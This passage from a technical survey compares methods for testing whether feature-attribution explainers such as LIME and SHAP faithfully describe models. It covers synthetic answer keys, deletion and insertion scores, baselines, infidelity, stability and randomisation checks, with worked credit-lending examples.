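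The failures also make the averages hard to compare, since each explainer's average covers a different set of models. LIME's error appeared to fall as the number of features rose, because the only large models it could explain were simple ones. Otherwise, every explainer's error grew as the researchers added features, interactions, or more features per interaction. SHAP came closest to the true contributions on both distances. Whether LIME or MAPLE came closer depended on the distance used.

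SHAPR did much worse than SHAP on interactions, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. SHAPR treats absent features conditionally, so on real data it aims to estimate different values from SHAP. In the random formulas, the features were independent, so both methods had the same target and the gap must come from how SHAPR estimates its values.

### Results on real data

In the second experiment, the researchers fitted two kinds of additive model to real datasets. One was a generalised additive model (GAM), which fits a smooth curve to each feature or a smooth surface to an interaction. The other was a sum of small neural networks, one for each effect. The researchers chose the effects at random and kept the models that predicted well enough.

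The Boston data cover house prices, and COMPAS covers the risk that defendants reoffend. The FICO data are applications for home-equity credit lines, like those in the lender example. MNIST contains handwritten digits, which the researchers shrank to 12 by 10 pixels and used with a convolutional network (CNN), a type of network for images. The table gives each explainer's average cosine distance from the true contributions. Some SHAPR entries are missing because the researchers' version did not handle categorical features.

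| Dataset | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston housing | Networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | Networks | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO | Networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
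| MNIST | CNN | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's errors range from 0.000 to 0.049, and LIME's from 0.062 to 0.949. LIME's error of 0.949, on the credit data, means that its contributions were almost at right angles to the true ones.

For LIME and SHAP, the MaIoU was 0.979 on Boston and 0.971 on COMPAS, so nearly all the comparisons there involved single features. It was 0.659 on FICO. On MNIST it was 0.5 for every explainer, because each effect in the network covered two pixels. The MNIST scores in the table therefore apply to pairs of pixels and don't measure whether an explainer credited the right pixel within a pair.

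The Boston data include a column calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each town, and the network used it to predict prices. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how far each explainer's contributions for this column were from the true ones, dividing the typical error by the spread of the middle half of the true values. SHAP's error was 0.129, and its explanations revealed the relationship fairly well. SHAPR's error was 1.68. LIME's was 3.04, and it recovered only the average contribution. MAPLE's was 3.59, and it missed the effect altogether, so an auditor who relied on it would have cleared a model that used race.

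Averages can also hide bad individual explanations. PDP, LIME and SHAPR gave several effects the wrong sign in their worst explanations of the Boston GAM. On MNIST, every explainer, including SHAP, did so for at least a few effects. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer's worst explanation limits its usefulness where the stakes are high. That seems right for an applicant, who receives only one explanation.

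### When the total is right and the parts are wrong

An explainer's contributions can add up to the right total without being faithful, and cosine distance can show how far they are from the true contributions. Suppose two effects truly contribute +3 and −1, and an explainer reports +1 and +1. Both pairs sum to 2, but the cosine distance between them is 0.55, and the explainer gives the second effect the wrong sign.

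To see whether this happens in practice, Carmichael and Scheirer ranked the explainers by how accurately the sum of their contributions predicted the model's output, then by fidelity, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It ranged from 0.2 for the GAM on FICO to 1.0 for the networks on COMPAS. They concluded from these correlations that accurate totals do not guarantee fidelity.

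The sign of these correlations is uncertain. In 2022 Carmichael and Scheirer defined the correlation using cosine distance, where a high value means low fidelity. The text of the 2023 version uses cosine similarity, where a high value means high fidelity, but its table caption still refers to distance and the numbers are unchanged. A correlation of 1.0 could therefore mean that accuracy ranked the explainers perfectly by fidelity or exactly backwards. The 0.2 correlation on FICO is weak either way. The COMPAS and FICO correlations are also based on only four explainers each, so the arithmetic in the previous example supports the conclusion better than the correlations do.

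This result concerns how well the surrogate matches the model at the cases being explained. Fitting well across many perturbations is a harder test, because the perturbations switch features on and off in different combinations and so constrain the individual coefficients.

### Whether the comparison is fair to LIME

SHAP's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Consider a model in which every effect has one feature. With absent features drawn independently, $v(S)$ is the sum of the applicant's own contributions for the features in $S$ and the average contributions for the rest. Adding feature $j$ replaces its average with its actual contribution, whatever else is in $S$:

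$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)=C_j-\mathbb{E}[C_j].$$

The Shapley value averages this difference over all orders. The difference is the same in every order, so $\phi_j=C_j-\mathbb{E}[C_j]$. The evaluator then adds $\mathbb{E}[C_j]$ back and gets $C_j$. SHAP's target therefore equals the test's correct answer by construction.

The same holds for interactions once MatchEffects has grouped them. By the sum rule, the attributions of the features in each effect add up to that effect's contribution minus its average. SHAP computed exactly, with the averages taken over the same reference data, would therefore have zero error on every model in the test. The errors it did make must come from estimation, such as sampling subsets of features or condensing the reference data, which the researchers reduced to 100 representative points. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute the explainers' shortcomings to assumptions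 such as independent features and local linearity, but these can't explain SHAP's errors on the random formulas, because the features there were independent and Shapley values don't require a linear model.

LIME differs because a slope multiplied by a feature's value is not generally the feature's contribution. For example, if a feature's effect is $f(x)=x^2$ and $x=0.5$, its true contribution is 0.25. With a very narrow kernel, LIME finds the slope at that point, which is 1, and the evaluator multiplies it by 0.5 to get 0.5, twice the right answer. With a very wide kernel and data spread evenly around zero, the fitted line is almost flat and the product is close to 0. At some width in between, the product would be 0.25 by coincidence.

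The narrow-kernel surrogate in this example is the line $x-0.25$, which is the best linear approximation of the curve near 0.5 and gives the correct output there. It fails only because the test counts the slope term as the contribution and leaves out the constant, −0.25. Some accurate surrogates that appear to lack fidelity may fail for the same reason.

The "true" contributions also depend on how constants are divided among the effects. If an evaluator raised the income effect by 5 for every applicant and lowered the joint effect by 5, the "true" contributions would change but the model's outputs would not, so an explainer with only query access could not detect the difference. The evaluator avoids this problem for SHAP by supplying the average of each true contribution, but does not do so for LIME or MAPLE. PDP has a related problem because the average output at a given income includes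 the average of all the other effects, and Carmichael and Scheirer describe no correction for it. Subtracting the average from each list of contributions, including the true ones, would make the comparison fairer by removing the arbitrary constants, although LIME's slopes would still mismeasure curved effects.

The researchers also ran LIME without its default binning, which would have changed the numbers again, and did not tune any explainer's settings. The table is good evidence against multiplying LIME's slopes by feature values and calling the results contributions, but weaker evidence against LIME as people normally use it.

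Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that their test can identify poor explainers but cannot prove that an explainer is faithful for all models. An explainer may do well on every formula in the test and still fail on a network with more complicated interactions. They also argue that we should not expect an explainer that does badly on additive models to do well on opaque ones. This inference is sound if the explainer estimates its own target badly, but not if it estimates a different target well. The test also assumes that the model treats perturbations as it treats real cases, which they check with a separate method.

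### Other ways to write the answer key

Other researchers have chosen different numbers as the correct answers for their tests. The simplest choice is the coefficients of a linear model. This works for LIME, whose coefficients are proportional to the model's own, but SHAP's correct value of zero for an average income would be counted as an error. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* criticises two earlier evaluations for using raw coefficients in this way.

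For curved models, Riccardo Guidotti proposed in 2021 using the model's slope with respect to each feature as the known answer. Carmichael and Scheirer object that a slope can be negative where the feature's contribution is positive. For example, the effect $1-x^2$ adds 0.75 to the output at $x=0.5$, but its slope there is −1. The objection holds if the explanation is supposed to give contributions, but the slope is the better answer for an applicant who wants to know how a slightly higher income would change the output.

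Another approach is to construct the data so that the correct explanation is known in advance. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) describes training a model to predict a weighted sum and checking explanations against the weights. *OpenXAI* (2022), a public toolkit, combines a synthetic data generator with real datasets, trained models and eleven measures of faithfulness, stability and fairness. Its generator produces clusters of cases for which the correct attributions are known, provided that the model is the most accurate one possible. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained in practice is not guaranteed to match those attributions.

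That gap between the data and the model is the main weakness of planted answers, as an experiment by Lee and colleagues illustrates. They placed shapes on textured backgrounds and measured how much of the attribution fell on the shape. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, three gradient-based methods put about 95% of the attribution for a convolutional network on the shape. When certain shapes tended to come with certain backgrounds, the figure dropped to between 50% and 53% because the network had learned to use the background, so even a faithful explanation should have scored low. For a vision transformer, another type of image network, the figure was only about 70% even on balanced data. We can't tell from the score alone whether the explainers were wrong or the transformer was using the background.

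Two benchmarks from 2026 deal with the gap in different ways. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, which concerns heat maps computed from a network's inner layers, places six kinds of shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It treats any attribution to the backgrounds as an error because they do not predict the class. This assumption is reasonable, but the transformer result is a reason to check it.

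*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 features. In its linear dataset, five determine the class and the other fifteen are noise. The benchmark defines a feature's correct attribution as the size of its weight multiplied by its distance from the mean, as a share of the total across all features. This is SHAP's formula for a linear model with independent features, except that it discards the sign, so an explainer could get the direction of every feature's effect wrong and still score perfectly. The benchmark scores only the cases that the network classified correctly, which in the linear dataset is about 921 out of 1,000. This makes it more likely that the network learned the intended rule, but a network can classify a case correctly while giving some weight to noise.

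Human annotations are the least suitable answer key, because agreement with them measures how plausible an explanation seems to people rather than how accurately it describes the model. A test scored against them would probably have counted LIME's correct finding about the newsgroup classifier as a mistake.

### Handcrafted networks and small interventions

Lee and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it computes exactly the intended function, which avoids the gap between data and model. Each network isolates one type of behaviour, much as a unit test in software isolates one function. They find the correct attributions by resetting features to a baseline, usually zero, and recording the change in output.

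Almost every method had zero error on a plain weighted sum of ten features, so tests on linear models do little to separate good explainers from bad ones. The methods differed when features interacted or cancelled each other out. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
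| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| LIME (Lasso) | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |

SHAP does worse than LIME here, the reverse of Carmichael and Scheirer's ranking. Lee and colleagues suggest that explainers built on linear surrogates struggle with nonlinear models. That can't fully explain Kernel SHAP's error, because its regression gives exact Shapley values for any model if it uses every subset of features. Shapley value sampling estimates the same values with a different method and had about an eighth of Kernel SHAP's error on cancelling features. Most of Kernel SHAP's error on that test therefore seems to come from poor estimation.

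The remainder may come from Lee and colleagues' answer key. Suppose a medical model lowers a patient's risk score by 2 for a normal temperature, unless the patient has taken a drug that reduces fever, in which case temperature has no effect. For a patient with both a normal temperature and the drug, the key removes the drug first and then the temperature, which assigns +2 to the drug and −2 to the temperature. Shapley values average over both orders of removal and give +1 and −1. Both answers sum to zero, as they should, and MatchEffects would accept either one, but under Lee and colleagues' key even exact Shapley values are wrong.

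Models with known answers are most useful for finding outright bugs, where definitions are not in dispute. One handcrafted network contained features that could not affect the predicted class. DeepLIFT, a method that uses a network's internals, should have assigned these features zero importance, but the version in the popular Captum library had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

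*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026), the latest of these benchmarks, again uses slopes to measure importance. It restricts each feature to a grid of evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and defines the feature's correct importance as the change in the model's output when the feature's value drops by one step. These importances are computed from the trained network itself, so they stay valid even if the network learned the task badly. The altered cases also remain on the grid, so they are not off-distribution.

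Their network classified cases with three features, using steps of 0.01. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the plain gradient got 0.980, Kernel SHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560. But the change over such a small step is almost exactly the slope times 0.01, so the gradient's success was nearly guaranteed, as SHAP's was in the earlier test. The ranking of SHAP and LIME also changed with the type of data. On time series with up to 1,251 points, LIME scored 0.442 and Kernel SHAP 0.007. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that SHAP scored poorly there because it treated every point as a separate feature, and perhaps because they had condensed its reference sample to save time.

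The effect $x^2$ at $x=0.5$ shows how much the keys differ. The second row assumes data spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the fourth row gives the value before the benchmark converts it into a share.

| What counts as correct | Used by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the sum | Carmichael and Scheirer | 0.25 |
| Contribution minus its average | SHAP's own target | −0.083 |
| Slope | Guidotti's 2021 benchmark | 1 |
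| Slope times value | *AGOP-IxG*, for its nonlinear datasets | 0.5 |
| Change when reset to zero | Lee and colleagues | 0.25 |
| Change after one step down | Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | 0.0099 |

Rescaling would reconcile some of these numbers but not all, since one is negative. An auditor who reads that an explainer came first in a benchmark needs to know which of these quantities the benchmark scored and whether the audit concerns the same one.

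A stand-in model also lets the auditor separate estimation error from differences in definition. If the model has ten features, the auditor can compute the exact Shapley values for a given set of reference data. The difference between those values and Kernel SHAP's output is estimation error, which more samples should reduce. Any difference between the exact values and the answer key comes from the definition, so it will remain however many queries the auditor makes.

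## Scoring explanations when the answer is unknown

An auditor can test explanations of the lender's model without knowing the correct explanation. If an explanation correctly ranks missed payments above age as a reason for a refusal, replacing the applicant's missed payments with a typical number should change the model's output more than replacing their age with a typical age. The auditor can submit both altered applications and compare the results.

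Most of the scores in common use repeat this check many times, and most need only query access. But the auditor must choose how to alter the application, and that choice can determine which explainer scores best.

### Removal scores

A removal score measures how a model's output changes as features are replaced in the order an explanation ranks them. The replacement, called the baseline value, might be zero, the column's average or, in an image, a patch of grey.

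Suppose there are $d$ features. Let $x^{-i}$ be the case with its $i$ highest-ranked features removed, and $x^{+i}$ the case with everything removed except those $i$ features. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the two most popular removal scores as

$$\text{Deletion}=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x^{-i}),\qquad \text{Insertion}=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x^{+i}).$$

If the ranking is right, the output falls quickly as the top features are removed and rises quickly as they are added back. A good explanation therefore has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Researchers often report the area under the curve of outputs, which is the same measure on a different scale.

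Here $f$ has to be the output that the features are supposed to support, which for a refused applicant is the model's score for refusal. The ranking also needs a rule for negative attributions. Sarpong and Commey describe ranking features by the absolute value of their attributions, while Picard and colleagues rank by signed value. A feature that counted strongly in the applicant's favour would have a large negative attribution, so it would come near the top of the first ranking and at the bottom of the second.

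Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which come from research on text, look at a single point on each curve. If $k$ is the number of features the explanation names,

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x^{-k}),\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x^{+k}).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after removing the features that the explanation names, and sufficiency is the drop after removing all the others. A good explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

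Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree completely. For example, one lender might approve only applicants with both a guarantor and a deposit, while another approves anyone with either. An applicant has both, the baseline is to have neither, and an explanation names only the guarantor. For the first lender, removing the guarantor turns the approval into a refusal, so the explanation gets the best possible score for comprehensiveness. But the guarantor alone would not have been enough, so it gets the worst possible score for sufficiency. For the second lender, the scores are reversed. An auditor who computed only comprehensiveness would reject a correct explanation of the second lender's decision, because the applicant would still have been approved with the deposit alone.

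An auditor who sees only the model's decisions can still draw a useful deletion curve by replacing the removed features with values from many reference cases instead of one fixed value. If the model refuses 63 of the 100 resulting inputs, the output at that step is 0.63. With 16 features and 100 reference cases, one curve takes 1,600 queries.

### How the baseline value decides the winner

Suppose a model computes $f=2a+b$ and the case is $a=1$, $b=5$, so the output is 7. The table compares a baseline of zero for both features with a baseline of the features' averages, which are −1 for $a$ and 4 for $b$.

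| | Baseline of zero | Baseline of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when $a$ is replaced | 2 | 4 |
| Drop when $b$ is replaced | 5 | 1 |
| Deletion score, $a$ ranked first | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Deletion score, $b$ ranked first | 2 + 0 = 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Insertion score, $a$ ranked first | 2 + 7 = 9 | 6 + 7 = 13 |
| Insertion score, $b$ ranked first | 5 + 7 = 12 | 3 + 7 = 10 |

Ranking $b$ first does better on both scores with zeros, but ranking $a$ first does better on both with averages, even though the model and the case are the same in each column.

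An explainer's score therefore depends on whether it represents a missing feature the same way the evaluator does. Gradient × Input gives 2 for $a$ and 5 for $b$, so it scores higher than an explainer that reports the slopes, 2 and 1, when the evaluator replaces removed features with zeros, and lower when the evaluator uses averages. SHAP gives 4 and 1 if its reference data have these averages, and 2 and 5 if its only reference case is (0,0). An evaluator who uses SHAP's own reference data as the baseline is largely repeating SHAP's calculation, so no explainer can score higher than SHAP on a linear model.

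Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. When the baseline is zero, any method that ranks features by weight times value gets the best possible deletion and insertion scores. Four common methods rank features this way: Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which blanks out one part of the input at a time and records the drop in the model's output) and RISE (which averages the model's outputs over many random masks).

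Their second proof uses a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a removed feature. Only the feature's weight then matters, not its value, and they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. They seem to have reversed a sign in the proof. The noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average, which in the example raises the output by 1 if it is added to $a$ and by 0.5 if it is added to $b$. Altering $b$ first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, but the gradient ranks $a$ first. The error does not affect the main conclusion, because the best ranking still depends on weight alone under this baseline and on weight times value under the other.

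### Testing eleven baselines on an image model

Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods applied to ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on over 2,000 photographs. They repeated the calculation with different baselines, 11 in the full study. Some added noise, some substituted a single value such as the mean, some shuffled or averaged the surrounding pixels, and some kept only part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one baseline to the next, and the rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer. Picard and colleagues warn that someone could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

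The insertion ranking was much steadier on ResNet50, and slightly less so on the transformer. Steadiness alone may not justify preferring insertion, because the altered images can be unusual to the network. The researchers measured this by each image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were well off-distribution, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

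The difference arises because insertion starts from an image containing only baseline values. According to Picard and colleagues, insertion favours whichever method gets the network out of that strange state in the fewest steps, and which method does so depends little on the baseline used. A stable insertion ranking is therefore weak evidence that the ranking reflects how the network treats real photographs.

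Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* how poor an explanation with a high insertion score can be. They optimised heat maps directly for the insertion score and compared them with those from established methods, using 3,000 images for each of two networks.

| | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion, optimised maps (higher is better) | 0.729 | 0.849 |
| Insertion, best established method | 0.487 | 0.566 |
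| Deletion, optimised maps (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.207 |
| Deletion, worst established method | 0.130 | 0.149 |

The optimised maps had by far the best insertion scores and the worst deletion scores, and they were fragmented and noisy. When the same optimisation started from an entirely black picture, it made the networks predict a chosen class more than 94% of the time, although a black picture contains no evidence for any class.

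Zhang and McMillan then disabled the internal channels that had supported each original prediction. The established methods they compared kept 36% to 46% of their insertion scores, while the optimised maps kept 79% and 82%. The optimised maps produced the right output through parts of the network that had mattered little to the original prediction. This test requires access to the network's internals, but an auditor with only query access could have caught the problem by computing the deletion score as well.

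The ranking still depends on the baseline when the two scores are combined into one. In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent ranking. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 methods and 10 baselines and found that the ranking still changed with the baseline. It also changes in the two-feature example, where the difference is 10 for $b$ and 4 for $a$ with zeros, but 2 for $b$ and 8 for $a$ with averages.

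### Removing information without leaving the data

Picard and colleagues require a baseline to remove the information in the features it replaces and to leave an input the model could plausibly receive. None of the existing baselines they measured did both. Those that removed the most information produced the strangest images, while those that kept images realistic left enough information for the network to recognise them. Many baselines were also not neutral, and for most of them the network confidently predicted a class even when the image contained only baseline values.

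They propose a baseline made for each network. An optimiser searches for an image $x^*$ that produces as little activity as possible in $h$, the network's last hidden layer:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x \lVert h(x)\rVert^2.$$

The search keeps the frequency content of typical photographs so that the resulting images stay fairly natural. These images differ greatly between networks, which suggests that what looks blank to a person is a poor guide to what is blank to a network.

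This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the others, but it was designed to do so. The researchers measured removal by the network's output scores, and an image that sets the last hidden layer's activations to zero reduces those scores to constants. A better trade-off also doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of explainers is right. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. It also requires access to the network's internals, so the lender's auditor could not use it.

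Researchers had already tried two other remedies. The first was ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), published by Hooker and colleagues in 2019. They argued that a model's output may drop after a removal because the altered input is unlike the training data, and not because an important feature was lost. ROAR removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, they are no longer off-distribution for it. If the explainer found the important features, accuracy should fall further than when the same number of features are removed at random. A companion test, KAR (Keep And Retrain), keeps only the top-ranked features.

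Sarpong and Commey call this one of the more defensible tests of fidelity, but note that it takes a lot of computation. Comparing five explainers at nine levels of removal requires training 45 new models, before any repeats or random controls. A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. In the example where A and B are always equal and the model outputs A, a correct explanation gives all the credit to A. If an evaluator removes A and retrains, the new model uses B and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. ROAR measures whether a retrained model can be as accurate without a feature. This is useful for deciding what data to collect, but it doesn't show which features the lender's model used.

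ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids retraining by keeping the original model. It fills each removed pixel with an estimate based on surrounding pixels, which makes the altered images look less unnatural. Zhang and McMillan suggest that ROAD might limit the kind of failure they found, but they did not test this.

Realistic filling can put back the information the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation ranks the snow as most important, so the deletion test removes it first, but an image generator given a dog in a snowy scene fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output barely changes, so the correct explanation gets a bad score.

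The same difficulty arises with tabular data. If an evaluator replaces A with a realistic value given that B is 1, the new value is also 1 and the output does not change, even though A is the only feature the model uses. If the evaluator fills in A without regard to B, the test detects A's importance but gives the model combinations of values that never occur. The score, like the explainer, can treat absent features either conditionally or independently. The evaluator should use the same treatment for both, because a removal score that fills in features conditionally cannot fairly test an explainer that treats them as independent.

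### Infidelity

Infidelity, proposed by Yeh and colleagues in 2019, replaces the ranking with a numerical prediction. The evaluator subtracts a random change $I$ from the case, uses the attributions $\phi$ to predict how much the output will fall, and compares the prediction with the actual fall:

$$\text{Infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The score is an average squared error, so lower is better. Unlike a removal score, it penalises attributions that are in the right order but have the wrong size.

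The product $I^{\top}\phi$ makes sense only if each attribution is a rate, the change in output per unit of the feature, but SHAP values are amounts. In the example $f=2a+b$, SHAP with the averages as reference gives 4 and 1. If the evaluator lowers $a$ by 1, the formula predicts a fall of 4, but the output falls by 2, so the squared error is 4 even though the SHAP values are correct. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average, which is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, recovers the slopes and brings the error to zero. In a nonlinear model no such conversion is exact, and the division is undefined if a feature is at its average. An auditor who sees a poor infidelity score for SHAP should first check whether the evaluator converted the values.

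Infidelity also depends on which changes the evaluator draws. Yeh and colleagues worked out the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity for a given distribution of changes:

$$\phi^*=\mathbb{E}\bigl[II^{\top}\bigr]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr].$$

This is the solution of a least-squares regression of the change in output on the changes in the features, which is close to what LIME computes. If an evaluator draws $I$ from the same distribution as LIME's perturbations, LIME without binning has an advantage, just as SHAP does when a removal score uses SHAP's reference data. Small changes favour gradients, while changes that reset whole features favour removal-based methods.

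Infidelity has no natural scale. Sarpong and Commey illustrate good reporting with a credit-risk model whose explanation has an infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise. Whether that is good depends on how much the noise changed the model's output. A simple baseline is the infidelity of an explanation that gives every feature zero, which equals the average squared change in the output. The explanation accounts for almost none of the change if the baseline is 0.013, but nearly all of it if the baseline is 0.5.

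### Stability under small changes

Two applicants with almost identical finances would expect almost identical explanations. The usual measure of this is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attributions when the case moves by no more than a distance $r$:

$$\text{Max-sensitivity}=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\ \lVert\phi(y)-\phi(x)\rVert.$$

An auditor can't examine every nearby case, so in practice they generate perhaps 50, explain each one, and take the largest difference from the original explanation. The result is a lower bound on the true maximum, because a case they didn't try may differ more. The features also need a common scale, or a change of one pound in income will count as much as a change of one missed payment.

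A low value is not evidence of fidelity, since an explainer that gave every applicant the same attributions would score zero. LIME's default binning produces a milder version of this problem because it treats applicants in the same bins alike. Its score will therefore look very good or very bad depending on how close the chosen applicants are to bin edges.

High values are also ambiguous. The explainer may be noisy, or the model may treat the two applicants differently, for example because it applies a strict limit on debt, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. Running LIME or SHAP several times on the unchanged applicant distinguishes these cases, because any variation between those runs can only come from sampling. If explanations of neighbouring applicants vary no more than repeated explanations of one applicant, the instability comes from the explainer, and more samples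 should reduce it.

An explanation can be made more stable without losing fidelity. Yeh and colleagues proved that averaging an explanation over nearby cases lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. In their experiments, averaging often improved both. But an averaged explanation describes a neighbourhood of cases, and averaging smooths away detail that may matter most to an applicant just on the wrong side of a cut-off.

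### Randomised weights as a sanity check

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no baseline. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer or all together, and explained the same prediction again. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so the explanation should change a great deal. If it stays roughly the same, it cannot be describing what the network learned. In a second version, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

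Guided backpropagation and deconvolution produce sharp, convincing outlines of objects, but they failed the first test because their heat maps looked much the same whether or not the network had learned anything. The maps were plausible without being faithful to the model, which explains why the check became popular.

Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because an explainer that got every sign backwards would still produce different explanations for a trained and an untrained network. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient, and they treat a pass as applying to the implementation and dataset tested, not to the method in general.

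The randomisation check is especially easy for LIME and SHAP to pass. Both build their explanations entirely from the model's outputs, so if randomising the weights changes those outputs, the explanations will almost certainly change too. One summary of the published evidence on randomisation has no results for either method. The methods that failed could do so because they pass information backwards through the network using modified rules, and the resulting explanations can trace the edges in the image. The lender's auditor also cannot run the check directly, because it requires altering the model. The auditor could run the shuffled-label version on a stand-in model, which would at least catch a programming error, such as a script that explains the wrong model.

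### Unequal removal in language models

Removing whole words from a text produces broken sentences, so researchers who explain language models have tried gentler methods. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed two scores, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, that treat each word's attribution as a probability. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in the input 80% of the time, and otherwise the software replaces its internal representation with zeros. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after this treatment, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every word is zeroed. Then

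$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ comes from keeping each word with the probability its attribution gives, and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ from removing each word with that probability. The first score is a soft form of sufficiency, and the second is a soft form of comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

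Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can score better on these measures simply by assigning high attributions. Higher attributions keep more words, and a model with more words to read behaves more as it did originally. On film reviews, with a version of the Llama model, random attributions kept about 80 words on average, while three gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. The random attributions also scored better on Soft-NS, with 0.132 compared with 0.087 to 0.089 for the gradient-based methods.

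Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises each attribution to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ is the attribution of word $i$. For example, two words with attributions of 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.4. If the target is 0.6, an $\alpha$ of ½ turns them into 0.8 and 0.4. The order does not change. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

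After the correction, random attributions came last on the sufficiency score for both models tested, as they should. On the comprehensiveness score, however, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random attributions only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context before any ranking can help.

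Huang and Chan also introduced an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which came first on average comprehensiveness for both models. On one model it led by 0.520 to 0.517. On the other it led by 0.919 to 0.887, but BoolQ, one of the five datasets, dominated the average because its scores were around 2 while the others were below 1. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would have come fourth. No method consistently did best on sufficiency. The correction is useful regardless of who proposed it, but the ranking of methods can depend heavily on how scores are averaged.

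The study did not include LIME or SHAP, and zeroed representations are still unlike natural text. But its lesson about unequal removal also applies to loan applications. If one explanation names three features and another names eight, removing the eight will usually change the output more. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator removes the same number of features for each explanation.

### Testing SHAP against interventions inside a model

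Some researchers with full access to a language model have replaced the usual scores with direct interventions on the model's internals. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas.

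The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, then used SHAP to explain the probe. To measure what each of 116 features did in GPT-2 itself, they increased the feature and recorded how far the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. They did all this with both a linear probe and a small neural network.

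| Rank correlation | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|
| Size of SHAP value with size of effect | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| Signed SHAP value with direction of effect | −0.054 | −0.157 |

The correlations for size were weak but statistically significant, while those for direction were not significant. Yet SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Gradient × Input agreed with one another on the neural probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for testing them against the model. Their figures support this, which is a reason to be wary of resolving the disagreements in Krishna and colleagues' study by majority vote.

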